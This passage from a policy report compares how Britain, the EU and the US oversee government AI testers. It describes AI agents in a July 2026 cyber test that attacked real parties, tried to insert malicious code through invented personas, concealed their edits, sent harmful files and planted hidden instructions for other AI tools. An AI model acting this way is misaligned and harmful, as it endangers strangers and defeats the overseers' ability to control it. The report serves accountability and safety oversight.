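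The same approach could sort the records of an AI assessment by how long they stay dangerous:

| Record | When the public could see it | Who could check it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The steps of the process and who takes part in the decision | Immediately | Not needed |
| A dated summary: the model's version, the kinds of test, the number of runs, the margin of error and any dissent | When the developer releases the model | Congressional committees |
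| The threshold | After a new one replaces it, if the old one gives nothing away | Cleared reviewers and the intelligence committees |
| Flaws found in real software | After the makers have repaired them | The makers and cleared reviewers |
| Test tasks and logs of successful attacks | Perhaps never | Cleared reviewers, an inspector general and GAO |

The dated summary would do the most good for the least risk. It would stop anyone from quietly revising the conclusion after something went wrong, and Congress would know which cases to ask about, though outsiders still couldn't repeat a test. For some classified tests, even the margin of error might reveal too much. In those cases, the official who removed it could give the committees a signed note explaining why.

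OpenAI's response to an incident in July suggests that quite detailed reports are possible. AI agents that the company was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own analysis, based on roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI chose to invite them, and embarrassing company information is easier to publish than military secrets. Still, this was a real attack on another company, and the public learned far more about it than about any review under the government's framework.

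A promise to release a record later needs a date, because without one an official can keep the record secret by doing nothing. Under a better rule, the government would publish each record automatically after, say, a year, unless a named official explained in writing what harm publication would still cause and set a new date. The surveillance court's history is somewhat encouraging, because Congress now requires the government to declassify the court's most significant opinions as far as practicable. The opinions come out late and with passages blacked out, but readers can see where the court thought the government had gone wrong.

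## How do Britain and the European Union check their assessors?

Britain's AISI publishes far more about its tests than the American teams do, but no Act of Parliament requires it to do so or sets out its purpose. The European Union, by contrast, has written its assessors' powers, and some checks on them, into law.

### AISI's place in government

AISI developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers were also seeking cooperation and investment from AI companies whose models AISI was testing. In 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their models in public services, and the OpenAI agreement also covered investment in Britain.

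Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the technology ministry. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and dealings with AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. A new AI taskforce, supposed to increase growth, is in the prime minister's office. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026) reports that the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but left the same minister responsible for both testing AI and promoting it.

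Ministers could also close AISI or merge it with another body without asking Parliament. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law that would make AISI an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. Two years later there is still no such law.

AISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for several years, and it signed new research agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile in The Indian Express.

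By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all humans’*, didn't deny this. It said AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but AISI had no right to the model and nobody to appeal to. In 2024 the Commons science committee asked ministers to name any developer that refused access. Doing so would take almost no effort and would at least let the public ask the company why.

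AISI's links to the centre of government have helped its warnings reach the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was AI adviser to Burnham's predecessor, though it is unclear whether she still advises the prime minister. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that on 30 November Burnham read MPs a letter in which AISI warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The government published the letter the same day. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the letter also warned that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would work on much more powerful systems. AISI can evidently give the prime minister bad news. But Burnham was already calling for new safeguards and the letter helped his case, so it shows less about AISI's freedom than a test result that embarrassed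 him would.

A less obvious drawback of AISI's links to GCHQ is that they limit which records the public can obtain. People can request AISI's records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts anything that came from GCHQ or relates to it. AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, and AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. As they do more work together, more of AISI's records fall under the exemption.

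### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes several posts in most months and releases for free the software it uses to run tests and search transcripts. Other researchers can use these tools to look for faults in its methods. AISI has said less about particular models. According to an earlier count in Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, it had tested 22 models without naming them and published detailed evaluations of only two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

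AISI has named more models in 2026, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra. But it chooses which results to publish, and readers can't tell how many tests it has withheld or whether a developer asked it to. A yearly list of the models tested, with a reason for each unpublished result, would help. AISI could leave out the name of any model whose existence was still secret.

### Parliament and the National Audit Office

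MPs have begun to question AISI directly. On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from four AI companies, and finally from AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order let MPs question each group about what earlier witnesses had said.

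The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It recommends dividing responsibility among three bodies. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the result. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the regulator would be separate from AISI and could demand access to models, delay their release or suspend a service. The regulator would also receive AISI's findings and have the power and staff to question them. But the ten weaknesses the committee lists mostly concern developers, and none is about who reviews AISI's own work.

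Committees can embarrass ministers, but getting them to answer questions is harder. When the business committee wrote to Narayan in September about AI regulation, he replied that the government was keeping all its options open and enclosed a newspaper article he had written (Narayan (2026)).

Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan that this was a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford doesn't run AISI, but he helped to organise the 2023 summit where Britain launched it, so the people who test Anthropic's models may well know him.

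The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, could examine AISI too. Its head serves a single ten-year term and decides what to investigate. By law he can examine whether a department spends money well but can't question the merits of its policy. In 2024 the office reported on how departments use AI, but it doesn't seem to have published anything about AISI's tests. The events of July 2026 would be a useful place to start.

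### When the testers became the hazard

AISI wanted to compare two "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which it tests a model's ability to attack. It had seven models try to find a protected piece of data, in 122 runs altogether. The models worked as agents, taking many steps by themselves. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse because a capable attacker might get round them.

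Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent people harmful files and left hidden instructions for other people's AI tools. One posted an offer to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.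 The runs were not independent, so 9 in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that some actions had limited effects. At the least, strangers had to protect themselves from a government test they didn't know about. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

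On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Narayan told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". That is a fair description of the response to the alert, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July and nobody was watching the runs live.

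### Who approved the test, and who reviewed it?

In its public account, AISI doesn't name anyone who approved the open internet access. It says the setting was standard in its cyber tests, and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. NASA got used to foam falling off the space shuttle in much the same way. AISI had also had a warning, which it reported in April. An agent in one of its sandboxes, the sealed-off computers it uses for tests, had worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators.

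Part of the cause was a faulty prompt, which in some runs made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in runs with the right instructions.

A signed approval with an expiry date would have helped, because someone would have had to approve open internet access for Mythos 5 itself instead of relying on an earlier decision about weaker models.

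AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after it found the problem. It also told GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and other affected parties. On 23 October it published a second study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The study recreated the test with simulated people and found that Mythos 5 often convinced itself, for bad reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved in similar ways.

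Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is a parallel review by the model's maker, published the same day. Having both reviews is useful because AISI had a reason to blame the model and Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. But both mainly examine why the model acted as it did. A reviewer also needs to ask why AISI's managers let an old decision stand, and neither AISI nor Anthropic is well placed to do that.

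AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still agreeing what the review would cover. No review seems to have appeared by early December. METR would be independent of AISI's managers, but it works in the same small field and might be reluctant to criticise a fellow tester. Britain has no standing body that investigates accidents like this, so AISI had to choose its own investigator.

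After the accident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and began checking old ones for similar behaviour that it might have missed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, and staff now have to justify internet access for each test. AISI also designed an experiment based on the accident, and found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

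### The American guidance of October 2026

In the United States, CAISI, an NSA security centre and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The practices cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to and breaks its operator's limits by doing so.

Several of the practices would have made the July incident less likely or shorter. The Vanguard USA describes advice that operators let agents reach only an approved list of sites through a monitored gateway, attack their own controls before relying on them, and plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent strays. Before restarting, an operator should check that the monitors and shutdown switches work, and senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable. This last requirement would resolve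 the question AISI's report leaves open, because a senior person would have to take responsibility for the decision.

The guidance also recommends using outside auditors and, where appropriate, telling the public about an incident as early as feasible. AISI did well at telling the public. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance draws on CAISI's own experience of running secure tests.

The advice is voluntary, however, and mainly for companies. It recommends that operators report incidents to CAISI and the NSA. If an agent escaped from one of CAISI's own tests, CAISI would be reporting to itself and to another body that helped write the advice. An inspector general or an accident board would be a better recipient.

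### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer that refuses access to a model on the European market risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has no comparable power. But a company could withhold from the Commission a model it isn't offering in Europe, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

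The Commission's AI Office can test a model only after consulting a board of representatives from the member states, and only on one of two grounds. Either the developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer has complied, or the Office is investigating a "systemic risk", broadly a danger serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Office can then demand access through the model's normal interface or ask for more, including source code.

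The Act also sets a public threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Anyone can read and criticise this figure, unlike the American cyber threshold. But it measures the amount of computation used in training, which doesn't determine how dangerous a model is. Developers whose models cross the threshold have extra duties, including safety tests. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers themselves propose how much risk is acceptable, and the AI Office has to judge whether the proposal is good enough.

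The AI Office has a dual mission too, because it also promotes European AI research and industry. The Act reduces this problem a little by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf.

A formal requirement that assessors be independent may not be enough. In 2020 the Commission hired the investment company BlackRock to study how banking rules should treat environmental risks, although BlackRock had large investments that such rules could affect. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission should have looked harder at this conflict. The Ombudsman partly blamed vague EU rules, and BlackRock kept the contract.

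### The scientific panel

The Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who serve two-year terms. They must be independent of every AI developer, publish a declaration of their interests and take instructions from nobody. The rule on developers is stricter than American conflict-of-interest law, which would let a tester with a small shareholding keep working. It may also exclude many people who have recently trained a frontier model.

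The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel has to give its facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or begin an evaluation. The panel can't demand information directly from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to obtain it.

An alert is a good remedy for a false clearance because the panel can send one without waiting for the Office to ask its opinion. But the Commission selects the panel's members, and the Act doesn't require it to act on an alert or publish one, so it could set a warning aside without the public knowing the warning existed. The Commission could fix this by publishing each alert, minus any dangerous details, with a short reply.

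### Review by the Court of Justice and the Ombudsman

A developer can challenge a fine or an order in the EU's General Court, usually within about two months, and can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They normally give the Commission some discretion on technical questions, but they check that it considered all the relevant facts and that those facts can support its conclusion.

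The EU's courts have sometimes examined whether expert advisers were qualified. A Munich university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty, and the European Commission refused because its advisers thought a European one would serve the same purpose. In 1991 the Court of Justice found the decision invalid, partly because nothing showed that the advisers knew enough about the research the microscope was for. An AI company could make the same complaint if a panel with no biologist judged a biological risk.

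In a 2002 case about an antibiotic in animal feed, European judges held that officials can reject their scientific committee's opinion but must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. If judges applied this rule to the AI panel, the Commission would in effect have to reply to it. But the rule would help only when the Commission took a formal decision that someone could challenge, and there is usually no such decision when it ignores an alert.

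Courts are also slow. Manufacturers sued in 2020 over the Commission's decision to label some powdered forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer. They won because the EU's expert committee had left relevant factors out of a calculation about particles in the lungs, but the last appeal didn't end until August 2025. A frontier model would have been obsolete long before then. In urgent cases, however, a judge can suspend a decision.

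As in the United States, companies have much better access to the courts than the people a false clearance puts at risk. A private citizen generally has to show that a decision affects her differently from everyone else, which is almost impossible when a danger threatens the whole public.

Any EU citizen or resident can complain to the European Ombudsman, free of charge, about delay, secrecy or a conflict of interest. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files and could find out whether the AI Office had left an alert unanswered, but her office isn't equipped to re-score a cyber test and her recommendations aren't binding. An earlier Ombudsman inquiry into the Commission's expert groups helped produce stricter rules on conflicts of interest in 2016.

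### Can one country's team check another's?

Foreign teams are attractive reviewers because their testers have no careers to protect in the country whose work they review. AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. They published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, o1 in December 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The wider international network has also run joint exercises, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents that covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

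Institutes can test a model together without checking each other's work. In the 2024 evaluations, the two institutes mostly ran different tests and reported them side by side, which covered more dangers but seldom showed whether one team had got a result wrong. The network's exercises are mainly meant to improve methods. If two teams discuss their results before either writes them down, they may also settle a disagreement that outsiders would have liked to see.

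Separate tests of the same model can reveal more. In May 2026 CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. In July AISI estimated that V4 Pro and another Chinese model were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Most of the difference may come from what each team measured, since AISI looked only at cyber skills. A sceptic might also point out that CAISI belongs to an administration that wants American AI to look far ahead. Each team could settle the matter by running the other's cyber tasks. Neither would need the developer's permission, because anyone can download V4 Pro.

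For unreleased American models, the best evidence that a second team helps still comes from the developers' 2026 safety documents, or "system cards", which credit findings to AISI and none to CAISI. This may be because AISI finds what other agencies overlook, as Transformer suggests, which would be a strong argument for a second team. CAISI may also have reported its findings privately, or found the same flaws later. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the two teams' logs.

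The two teams also share weaknesses. They need permission from the same few companies, which could admit one team and refuse the other. Many evaluators use AISI's free testing software, so a fault in it could mislead several countries at once. The American cyber benchmark is classified, and the US government may not share it even with close allies. A government that depends on another for intelligence may not want to say publicly that its ally's testers were wrong.

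A small exchange could avoid some of these problems. Each year, AISI and CAISI could give each other the full logs of two or three finished assessments, chosen at random. The reviewers would write down their criticisms before and after talking to the original testers, and each government would receive both versions. The EU's AI Office could join for models on the European market, though developers might object to sharing information with a body that can fine them.

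### The three systems compared

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The government chooses AISI's head, and no law protects the post | The Commission chooses the AI Office's head and the scientific panel | The Commerce Secretary appoints CAISI's head, though the White House removed one in 2026; the president appoints the NSA's director with the Senate's consent |
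| Publication | No legal duty, but AISI publishes often | The Commission must list models with systemic risk, but the Act doesn't require it to publish evaluations or alerts | No legal duty; CAISI has published little since June 2026 and the NSA's benchmark is classified |
| Outside review | Commons committees and the National Audit Office; METR by invitation | The scientific panel, the Ombudsman, the European Parliament and the EU's Court of Auditors | Congress, GAO and inspectors general |
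| Appeal | Little to appeal against, since AISI can't bind anyone | Developers can go to the General Court, then to the Court of Justice on points of law; the public rarely can | Little to appeal against in an assessment; companies can challenge export restrictions only on narrow grounds |
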